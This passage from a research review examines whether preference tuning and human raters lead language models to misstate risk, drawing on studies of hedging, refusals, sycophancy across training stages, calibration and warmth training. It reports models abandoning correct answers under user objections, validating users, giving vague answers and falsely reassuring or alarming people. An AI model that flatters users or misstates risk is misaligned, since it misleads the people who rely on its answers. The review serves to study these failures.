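| Caution phrases | +0.05 | 0.16 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.20 |

Caution phrases had almost no effect on ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.4 points, so any real effect would be tiny compared with that of length. Refusal language clearly lowered ratings, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, fourth of the seven qualities in the analysis, behind helpfulness, factuality and fluency.

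Participants may have valued safety highly even if it didn't decide which answer they chose, because nearly all the answers may have seemed safe. They gave the answers they chose an average of 85.1 for safety, the highest average of any quality. Caution phrases were also unrelated to how safe an answer seemed (a standardised association of −0.01), so participants apparently didn't judge safety by the number of warnings and disclaimers.

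Chen and colleagues report another result that supports this reading. Participants who put more weight on safety than on other qualities did not clearly reward caution phrases more than other participants did, but they did give higher ratings to models that others considered safe.

The penalty for refusal language also varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, larger than the average penalty of 2.14. If the penalties follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants favoured refusal language. A reward model that learns one score for everyone would mostly learn the majority's dislike of it.

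The list of caution phrases is too broad to show how people feel about warnings. It includes "dangerous" and "emergency", but also "consult your", "it is important to note" and "respectfully". It counts "risk" in both "there is no risk" and "there is a serious risk". If participants liked specific warnings and disliked stock advice to see a professional, the two effects could cancel out. A real warning also makes an answer longer, and longer answers got higher ratings, but the estimate holds length fixed and so excludes this effect. If one model warned in nearly every answer, the analysis would attribute most of the effect to that model and not to its warnings.

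### Vague answers are a separate problem

A reward model can penalise hedges and still favour vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Its example of a vague answer, which contains no hedge, is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The specific version is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

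In one study, people and four reward models chose between vague and specific answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research. The answers were written using double rewrites to limit side effects. The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice more than half the time, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Retraining them on examples in which the vague answer loses reduced the disagreement by 22.8 percentage points.

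For the solvent tank, a vague answer might be "Thinned walls can leak, which can affect nearby homes and the environment." It sounds confident but doesn't tell the resident whether the chance is 3% or 30%. If reward models favour such answers about hazards too, they could discourage language models from stating any probability. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested research questions, where readers expect precision, so the effect on questions about danger is unknown.

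They also found that three commercial language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A model tuned on AI ratings may therefore learn the AI judge's preferences more than any human rater's.

### Why a penalty on hedges isn't a penalty on warnings

Each of these answers to the person with the weak arm combines one choice about certainty with one about danger:

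| | Plain | Hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | "You are at high risk of a stroke." | "I can't be sure, but you may be at high risk of a stroke." |
| Reassurance | "This is harmless." | "I can't be sure, but this is probably harmless." |

A penalty on hedges moves answers from the right column to the left, and a penalty on warnings moves them from the top row to the bottom. The findings of Zhou et al., Leng et al. and Fein et al. concern only the columns. They don't show which row a reward model favours, so the pressure could be towards alarm, towards reassurance or neither.

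The formula for preference tuning shows how a hedge penalty alone can change a model's answers. Suppose a reference model gives a hedged answer 60% of the time, says plainly that the symptoms are harmless 30% of the time, and says plainly that they are dangerous 10% of the time. If a hedge lowers the reward by 0.2 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the hedged share by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, before rescaling. The shares become 17%, 62% and 21%. Both plain answers are now about twice as common, so the penalty increases both false reassurance and false alarm, and the patient is most likely to hear the plain answer the model already favoured.

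Hedges and warnings overlap in practice because most dangers are uncertain. "A stroke could follow within days" is a warning, but a program that searches for words like "could" may count it as a hedge. A reward model that has learned to penalise such words might also penalise accurate warnings about things that may not happen. This would favour reassurance, at least when the reassuring answer is easier to state without them.

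Whether raters favour caution can also depend on what they were asked to do. Reward models trained mainly on Bai, Jones and colleagues' helpfulness judgments failed on their harmlessness judgments, and vice versa, so some features of an answer must have raised its reward in one set and lowered it in the other. Refusals are an obvious candidate, since refusing a dangerous request avoids harm but refusing an ordinary one is unhelpful. Warnings might reverse in the same way, but the result doesn't show the separate effect of either feature.

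Combining the two halves could hide such a reversal, because a gain in one would offset a loss in the other. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on the public version of Bai and colleagues' data and gave them extra information about each answer, including its length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal. The extra information improved the models' predictions, but each feature had only a weak effect on its own and the combinations mattered more. A reversal would produce that pattern, but so would many other things. Estimating the effect of refusals separately in each half would distinguish a reversal from the other explanations.

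The PRISM ratings provide more direct evidence that context matters. The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in those about topics participants chose themselves. Raters were also slightly more favourable to caution phrases after longer prompts. These effects changed in size but did not clearly reverse, and neither result compares a helpfulness dataset with a harmlessness one.

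Among these studies, the caution phrases in PRISM come closest to measuring warnings, but they also include several other things. The analysis also doesn't separate questions about real dangers from questions about harmless ones, so it can't show whether people rate answers higher for accurate warnings and lower for false ones. A better test would extend the comparison of real and absent hazards to the four kinds of answer in the table above, and have Fein and colleagues' five reward models score them. The difference between the columns would show how much a hedge lowers the score, and the difference between the rows would show how much a warning raises it. Human raters should judge the same answers, because a reward model's score alone can't show whether a preference came from the raters or from the way the model learned to imitate them.

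## What does preference tuning change in a base model?

A reward model's preferences affect how a language model states risk only if training passes them on to that model. The direct way to check is to ask a model the same questions before and after preference tuning. This is hard because a base model doesn't really answer questions, and preference tuning is only one of several kinds of training between a base model and a released chatbot.

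### Questions that a base model can answer

A base model may follow a question with more questions or a forum thread. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave base models requests for personal advice, and a second model judged only 15–48% of the answers both coherent and relevant. For the open model OLMo 3 7B, 26% of all the base model's answers to one set of questions offered the user emotional validation, compared with 47% of the coherent ones. After SFT, the share was about 84% by either count. SFT therefore seems to add 57 percentage points if all answers are counted, but 37 if only coherent ones are.

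Researchers have three ways around the problem. One is to write the question as unfinished text, such as "The chance of a stroke in the next week is", and let the model complete it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared base and tuned models' forecasts this way because base models don't reliably follow chat templates (the markup that separates a user's turns from the assistant's).

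Another way is to read the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, instead of having it write an answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the letters. For almost every model, the most probable letter matched the one the model went on to write at least 98.5% of the time. The main exception was the base version of Mistral 7B, which wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases.

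The same method could turn letters into a stated risk. If letter $k$ stands for a risk of $m_k$ and the model gives it probability $P_k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_k P_k\, m_k}{\sum_k P_k}$$

Suppose three letters stand for 1%, 5% and 20%, and a base model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is the weighted average, 0.031 divided by 0.4, or about 8%. The total probability of 0.4 is also worth reporting, because it shows that the model was more likely to write something other than one of these letters. If the total were 0.01, the 8% would mean very little.

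The third way is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the real question so that the base model picks up the pattern. But the examples can influence the answer. A model that has just been shown risks of 2%, 3% and 5% is likely to continue in that range, so the examples should cover the whole scale, and trying several sets is better than using one.

Whichever format researchers choose, they should use it on both models. Imagine these stated risks for one patient:

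| Model | Completion format | Chat format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 14% | 9% |
| Preference-tuned | 13% | 8% |

Comparing a base model completing a text with a tuned model chatting mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. The figure falls from 14% to 8% in this comparison, but training accounts for only one percentage point of the fall and format for the other five. Yao and colleagues ran every model in both formats, including base models inside a chat template. The template neither created nor removed the sycophancy they were studying, but it did account for part of the extra confidence of two tuned models.

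Matching the format still doesn't isolate preference tuning. Before it comes SFT, often with examples of how to refuse dangerous requests. After it, some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, where no rater is involved. With $\ell$ again standing for the log-odds of "low risk" over "high risk", the whole change is

$$\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{base}} = (\ell_{\text{SFT}} - \ell_{\text{base}}) + (\ell_{\text{pref}} - \ell_{\text{SFT}}) + (\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{pref}})$$

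Only the middle bracket is due to preference tuning. In the idealised formula from the start, it equals $\Delta r/\beta$. Measuring it requires a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, from before preference tuning and another from after. Meta doesn't release this pair for its own Llama 3.1 chat models. A few open projects do, including OLMo 3, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 (which starts from a Llama 3.1 base model), and most of the evidence on individual training stages comes from them.

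### A more cautious investor

The most striking result about risk comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*. They fine-tuned three versions of Mistral 7B, each on about 60 examples of one kind of behaviour (harmless, helpful or honest), and a fourth on all 180, holding back a quarter of the examples each time for testing. They asked each version 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The version trained on all three kinds of example answered "risk-averse" nearly 98% of the time.

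Preference tuning also changed the model's investment choices. The researchers offered each version $10 and asked how much it would put into an asset that had an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. The base model invested an average of $6.98 and the combined version $1.82. The harmless version invested exactly $5 every time.

On average this bet neither gains nor loses money, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly should stake nothing, and staking $1.82 is not excessively cautious. A choice between US shares and government bonds is more informative. When the prompt gave returns from recessions, the starting model put 43% of the money into shares and the combined version put in 4%. With returns from other periods, the figures were 54% and 35%. The combined version also invested the least when the researchers told all the versions to love risk.

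All of this evidence concerns *risk preference*, meaning how much risk a model accepts when it knows the odds. Like the earlier token gambles, it doesn't test how models state risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses tools from behavioural economics to measure how fine-tuning and RLHF change risk preference. It treats attitudes to gains, losses and probabilities separately.

One part of Ouyang and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring a belief. They gave each version of the model executives' statements to investors and had it rate whether the company would cut or raise its capital spending, on a scale from −1 (cut) to 1 (raise). The average was 0.124 for the starting model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the combined one. The decline could reflect growing pessimism, but the researchers scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero,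 so the combined version may just have given those answers more often.

There are two bigger problems for anyone who wants to blame raters. First, the starting model wasn't a base model. The page for OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227* describes it as a merge of four models, all of which other developers had already fine-tuned. (The researchers also disagree with themselves about where it started. Their introduction calls most of its answers risk-neutral, and a later section calls them risk-loving.)

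Second, the experiment doesn't seem to have involved preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a reward function with a built-in bias towards safety might explain the caution, but the fine-tuning they describe has no reward model. If there was no preference tuning, fewer than 150 training examples were enough to change the model's attitude to risk without anyone rating its answers. The combined version was also trained on three times as many examples as the others, and no version was trained on 180 unrelated examples, so the amount of training may explain part of its extra caution.

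*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the work, covers 50 models and reports that a 10% higher ethics score is associated with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk. The pattern therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to one model, but this version doesn't separate the stages of training any better than the earlier one.

### Firmer answers

*Confidence*, or how sure a model is that its answer is right, is a different quantity again. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so preference tuning might be expected to increase confidence, and early evidence suggested that it did. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training had made its calibration worse. Many people attributed this to RLHF, but another calibration study from the same year attributed poor calibration more to instruction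 tuning (another name for SFT).

Newer measurements suggest that both stages contribute. Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds between a model's most likely answer and its second most likely. Across five families of open models, training after the base stage multiplied the typical gap by 2 to 20. In Tülu 3 the gap grew during SFT and again during DPO, and in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Accuracy barely changed on three of the four question sets and changed by up to 17 points on the other. The released models typically gave their most likely answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy.

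Preference tuning can multiply a base model's log-odds or shift them toward one kind of answer, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a base model gives "high risk" a probability of 30% for one patient and 70% for another. If tuning doubles the log-odds, the probabilities become 16% and 84%. If tuning instead subtracts about 0.85 from the log-odds of "high risk" for every patient, because raters like reassurance, they become 16% and 50%. A test on the first patient alone would therefore not show whether tuning had made the model's answers more reassuring or its probabilities more extreme.

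### Forecasts of an epidemic

Merrill and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing stated risk, because it measured what models predicted would happen. They simulated 100 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They gave base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 the first 60 steps of each epidemic, all from the rising phase, as unlabelled numbers. Each version then continued every series ten times, for up to 210 further steps.

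To score the spread of these continuations, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is $z$ or less, $y$ is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 if $z \ge y$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold (more than 100 infections, more than 101 and so on), and lower is better. These are the averages at step 210, leaving out the most extreme series:

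| Model | Base | Chat version | Series on which the chat version was at least 10 times worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |

These extreme numbers come from compounding. Growth of 5% a step multiplies infections by about 28,000 over 210 steps, and growth of 10% multiplies them by about 490 million, so a modest error in the growth rate produces an enormous error in the number of infections. At step 16 the versions scored about equally well. On a control set where the numbers rose linearly, the chat version was 20% worse at the smaller size and no worse at the larger one.

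The large errors were overestimates, so training after the base stage made the models exaggerate a danger. Raters probably didn't teach them to do that directly, since few raters are likely to have compared two lists of bare infection counts. More likely, the chat versions committed more strongly to the pattern they had detected, as they do to multiple-choice answers. That would distort the stated risk without any pressure from raters.

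Merrill and colleagues say the gap can't be attributed specifically to RLHF, because the contrast also includes instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats. They also tested all four models with number continuation, which is fair to the base models but isn't how people talk to the chat versions. They don't claim that the same gap would appear if people asked for a forecast in the usual way. Gruver and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction in 2023, when chat versions of Llama 2 forecast worse than their base models.

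In a separate benchmark built on a strategy game, they also found that more capable models scored better on a Brier score at a single threshold but worse on CRPS, even when both scores came from the same long-range forecasts. This matters for designing similar tests, because a test that only scores whether infections will pass 1,000 doesn't penalise a model for predicting that they might reach a billion.

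### Is preference tuning to blame for sycophancy?

No study has yet tracked stated risk through every stage of training. Several have tracked sycophancy this way, but their results differ on which stage matters.

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in three ways. In the first test, a user disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question. In another, a user describes their views and asks the model to take a side, so 50% would be neutral. The last is the test of personal advice, which counts answers that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers:

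| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
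| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause.

The 92% figure overstates how much of Tülu 3's sycophancy on opinions was already present after SFT, because a model with no leaning would score 50, not 0. Measured from 50, SFT reached 83% of the later score. Preference tuning supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained over the base model, or more than a third. OLMo 3 also became slightly more sycophantic on all three tests during preference tuning, but its largest increase on opinions came afterwards, during reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

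Some changes in personal advice were larger than the averages show. Some questions came from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On these questions, preference tuning raised the share of OLMo 3's answers that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84% and the share that validated the person from 74% to 88%, but lowered the share that accepted the person's framing of the situation from 88% to 71%. Tülu 3 also became more indirect, going from 67% to 83%, while SmolLM3 became slightly less so. An indirect answer is the closest thing in the study to a vague statement of risk, so the changes in indirectness may be its most relevant result. However, the averages in the table do not include indirectness or framing on these posts.

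Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how far each dataset's texts lay along it. The SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. However, the number of examples doesn't reliably show how much a dataset influenced a model, because preference tuning trains on the contrast between two answers, and a model can learn something from that contrast that neither answer shows on its own.

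### A preference that nobody expressed

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 short objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

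Nothing in the preference data seemed to teach this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found no case in which the model wrongly gave in to an objection. The chosen answers agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

The explanation lies in who wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. DPO teaches a model to become more like whatever produced the chosen answers and less like whatever produced the rejected ones. If one model writes all the answers of each kind, the reward that best explains the labels is

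$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and the rejected model would write answer $y$. Any habit that distinguishes the two models earns a reward, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. The same could happen to stated risk. If the large model called symptoms "low risk" 40% of the time and the tiny one 20%, "low risk" would earn $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, without anybody having preferred it.

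Blank and colleagues tested this by changing the data. The rate was 35% when they trained on this half alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones. They also trained 15 models on answers from other pairs of writers, and the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. Imitating the chosen answers through SFT produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, so most of DPO's effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

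This is the best causal evidence that preference tuning can increase sycophancy. However, nobody compared the answers in that half of the data. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so preference tuning can change a model in ways that don't come from raters' judgments.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies agree more about the direction of DPO's effect than their titles suggest. Both found that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and made the official version of Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give up a correct answer. But when Blank and colleagues gave Tülu 3 new preference data written by the same two Qwen models, the rate at which it gave up correct answers more than doubled, which suggests that DPO's effect depends on the training recipe.

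The size of the effect differed between the two studies. On disputed facts, Yang and colleagues saw OLMo 3 rise from 60.5% to 63.8%, an increase of 0.14 in log-odds. Blank and colleagues saw a rise from 12% to 32%, an increase of 1.24 in log-odds, so different starting points don't explain the gap. The tests applied different kinds of pressure. Blank and colleagues used brief objections that offered no other answer. Yang and colleagues' users always proposed a wrong answer, sometimes with invented arguments or a fake citation, and in half of the exchanges they did so before the model had answered.

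That last detail turns out to matter a great deal. Yao and colleagues tested the two situations separately, on 13 checkpoints. To do so they distinguished how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a user moves it. The *gap* is the lead, in log-odds, of the model's own answer over the one that the user suggests, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

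The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as big as the original gap. Suppose a user's remark pushes a base model with a gap of 1 by 1.5, and pushes its tuned descendant, which has a gap of 6, by 3. The base model switches and the tuned model keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic, although the remark moved it twice as far.

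Base models already shifted their answers toward a suggestion included with the question, and they shifted more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Ten comparisons of this kind came out the same way in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") produced at least half the shift that a professor's endorsement did, so much of the effect isn't deference to anyone.

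The pattern was different when the objection came after the model had answered. The base models mostly kept their correct answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every tuned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. This tendency was present by the end of SFT. Afterwards it grew in OLMo 2 and shrank in Tülu 3, and the Tülu 3 result fits what the other two teams found. Yang and colleagues' test of disputed facts averages over both situations, so it could easily miss a change that affects only one of them.

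Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories and found that models usually began giving way to user disagreement before any SFT. They used short moral stories, such as one about somebody who puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is allergic to nuts. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. They counted only changes beyond those that followed the neutral remark.

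This control matters for base models. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 dropped the verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Yang and colleagues did not use such a control, so some of the very high rates for base models on disputed facts may just reflect instability.

Huang and Cai's result seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly stand firm. But a verdict that researchers have put in a model's mouth should be easier to dislodge than a correct answer that it chose itself. The approaches compare like this:

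| Study | What the user does | Whose first answer | Where the behaviour appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Proposes a wrong answer, states an opinion or asks for advice | The model's, if there is one | Mostly by the end of SFT |
| Blank and colleagues | Objects without naming another answer | The model's, always correct | Grows with DPO in OLMo 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | Suggests an answer along with the question | Nobody's | Base model |
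| Yao and colleagues | Objects after the model has answered | The model's, always correct | By the end of SFT |
| Huang and Cai | Disagrees with a moral verdict | The researchers' | Usually before SFT |

Huang and Cai measured how much more often OLMo 3 flipped its answer when a user stated a contrary opinion. This effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of a late phase of pretraining, just as the developers mixed in examples of instructions. The released base model had already been through this phase, so a base model's answers don't show what a model would say before it was shown how an assistant talks.

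Averages can stay nearly the same while the details change. From base to final model, the extra flips typically changed by only 11 points, up or down. But the pattern of which stories made a model change its verdict was largely new, and it formed during SFT and preference tuning. Two chat models built on the same Llama base differed widely on the peanut story. Hermes 3's probability of changing its verdict was 12% after a neutral remark and 94% after the user disagreed, while the figures for Meta's own version were 49% and 60%. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference tuning to predict which stories would sway the final model removed 85% of the remaining error, whereas using a differently trained model from the same base removed 19%.

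Preference tuning might likewise leave a model's average stated risk alone while moving its false reassurance from rashes to chest pain.

### What a change in stated risk would mean

Suppose that 12 in 100 people with certain symptoms turn out to be seriously ill, and a model states these risks at successive stages:

| Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 8% | 11% |

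SFT lowered the model's stated risk by ten points, and preference tuning then raised it by three, bringing it closer to the truth. Comparing only the base model with the tuned one shows a net fall of seven points, which could be mistaken for evidence that raters had taught the model to reassure people.

Example answers that describe most symptoms calmly can plausibly shift the risk a model states. The Mistral experiment suggests that a few examples might be enough, at least for risk preference. A shift in stated risk after tuning therefore need not come from raters, even when it goes in the direction they are supposed to like.

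Even if a behavior doesn't change during preference tuning, raters may still be its original source. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had already been through preference tuning, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data for the models they tested. If raters taught one of those stronger models to soothe frightened patients, its example answers could pass the habit on, and the change would appear during SFT. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a set of human preference data and found that it lay less far in the sycophantic direction than the models' own SFT or preference data. This is slight evidence against raters as the original source, but it comes from only one dataset and concerns agreement, not risk.

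Researchers could test what preference tuning changes by varying only the training data, as Blank and colleagues did. They could make several copies of the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3. They would tune one on people's judgments of pairs of answers about health and other hazards, one on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and one on the same pairs with labels based only on which answer is more accurate. They would train another copy only to imitate the preferred answers. All the copies would then estimate risks whose true frequency is known, in both completion and chat format.

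If swapping the preference labels reverses the shift in stated risk, the raters' judgments caused the shift. Only the part of the shift that is absent from the copy tuned for accuracy would be due to pressure from raters. The same model should write both answers in every pair. Otherwise, the copies might learn the difference between two writers, as OLMo 3 did, and that difference would look like a human preference.

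## How do the three tests combine to identify rater pressure?

Paired prompts measure how far a tone moves the stated risk of a finished model, but part of that movement may predate preference tuning. Running the same pairs on the base model makes it possible to subtract that part. If $R(1)$ and $R(0)$ are a model's average stated risks with and without the tone, the *difference in differences* is

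$$\text{DiD} = \left[R_{\text{tuned}}(1) - R_{\text{tuned}}(0)\right] - \left[R_{\text{base}}(1) - R_{\text{base}}(0)\right]$$

In log-odds of "low risk", the tuned model's response to a frightened tone is the reference model's response plus a term for the reward, and the subtraction leaves only that term. With the reward again split into accuracy, $a$, and everything else, $s$, this gives

$$\text{DiD} = \frac{\left[\Delta a(\text{fright}) - \Delta a(\text{calm})\right] + \left[\Delta s(\text{fright}) - \Delta s(\text{calm})\right]}{\beta}$$

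Both prompts describe the same facts, so "low risk" should get the same credit for accuracy in each, and the first bracket should be zero. The second bracket is rater pressure, the extra credit that reassurance gets because the user is frightened.

This argument can fail in several ways. The first bracket isn't zero if the tone carries evidence, or if raters overlook errors more easily in a soothing answer. If the comparison starts from a true base model, it also includes the effects of SFT. Any pressure that is the same for calm and frightened users still cancels out.

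### Warmth training

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides real numbers for the calculation. The researchers collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models to imitate the warm replies, and asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some prompts the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

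An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that warmth training raised errors by 7.60 percentage points on prompts without a stated belief and by 10.98 points on prompts with one. The difference in differences, also called the interaction, is 3.38 points. (Subtracting the models first and the prompts second gives the same answer as the formula above.)

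The accuracies in the preprint's appendix give a positive interaction for all five models, from about 1 percentage point for Llama 3.1 70B to about 6 for Qwen 2.5 32B. Part of this interaction comes from the choice of scale. Errors were already more common when the user stated a belief, and the same change in log-odds changes a 24% error rate by more percentage points than a 19% one. The effect of warmth training was 44% larger in percentage points when the user stated a belief, but only about 25% larger in log-odds. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

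Sad users most closely resemble the frightened patient in this study. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", warmth training raised errors by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 7.4 for plain questions. But the effect varied by model. On questions without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap between the original and warm versions in Qwen and the two Llama models, and narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Telling the model that the stakes were high or low made almost no difference to the gap.

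Almost any fine-tuning might have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. For Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B, the appendix lists enough results to calculate the interaction for cold training too, and it was slightly below zero in both. This is good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the effect. Warmth may not have been the only cause, because the instructions to GPT-4o also asked for "sincere reassurance", which can change the content of a medical answer.

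The study provides little evidence about raters. The warmth training was SFT, and nobody compared two answers during it. The original models were also finished chat models, so any earlier rater pressure was already present in both the original and warmth-trained versions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to put warmth ahead of accuracy from raters or from human conversations, but they tested neither idea.

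Even without SFT, adding written instructions to be warm raised Qwen's errors by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a wrong belief. A difference in differences between two chatbots could therefore come from instructions that the user never sees. The study measured wrong answers rather than probabilities of harm.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that 19 in 100 people with certain symptoms are seriously ill. Each model estimates the risk from a neutral description, and again from one that adds a plea for comfort but no new evidence. All the numbers are invented:

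| Case | Base, neutral | Base, comfort-seeking | Tuned, neutral | Tuned, comfort-seeking | DiD (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 18% | 17% | 9% | −6 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

In case A, the plea lowers the tuned model's estimate by 8 points and the base model's by 2. The other 6 points arose during training and made the answer less accurate, since the tuned model's estimate of 9% is 10 points below the true figure. This suggests rater pressure if the reward model also scores reassurance higher when the user asks for comfort. If it doesn't, SFT is a more likely source.

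In case B, tuning corrected the estimate by lowering it 11 points. The fall could still be learned reassurance that happened to correct the estimate, because a general push towards reassurance would also lower a figure that started too high. Testing symptoms whose risk the base model underestimates would settle this. Training for accuracy should raise those estimates, while a push towards reassurance would lower them further.

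In case C, the paired prompts don't reveal the error. The tuned model states a risk 10 points higher than its base model does, but the correction in case B was about as large, so the size of the change doesn't show whether it is an error. Comparing the stated risk with the reference risk does, because 30% is 11 points too high for everyone. If the reward model rewards false warnings, raters are a plausible cause of the over-caution.

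### Matching results to explanations

These are the main patterns and the explanation that each one supports:

| Effect of tone | Accuracy of stated risk | Reward model | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows during preference tuning | Falls | Favours reassurance more when the user wants it | Rater pressure that depends on tone |
| None | Falls for all users during preference tuning | Favours false warnings, or false reassurance | Uniform rater pressure |
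| None | Rises | Favours whichever answer is right | Tuning corrected the model |
| Same in base and tuned models | Either | No extra credit for tone | Habit from pretraining |
| Appears during SFT, then stays | Usually falls | No extra credit for tone | Imitation of example answers |
| Grows during preference tuning | Falls | No extra credit for tone | Side effect of the training method or of who wrote the answers |
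| None on the topics that a rule covers | Probability may be right while advice is cautious | Depends on raters' instructions | Deliberate developer policy |

A company policy can be hard to distinguish from rater pressure. For example, a company might decide that its chatbot must send everyone with chest pain to hospital. If the company tells raters to prefer such answers, the reward model will favor them, just as it would if raters simply liked them. Having raters judge the same answers with and without those instructions would distinguish the two. If the rule is in the chatbot's written instructions instead, the effect should disappear when the model is tested without them.

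The training method can also change answers when no rater preferences are involved. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same data by SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT kept the model's confidence well calibrated, while the other two made calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred answers were just the training labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or blanks. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, possibly because training on answers marked as correct made it more confident in general.

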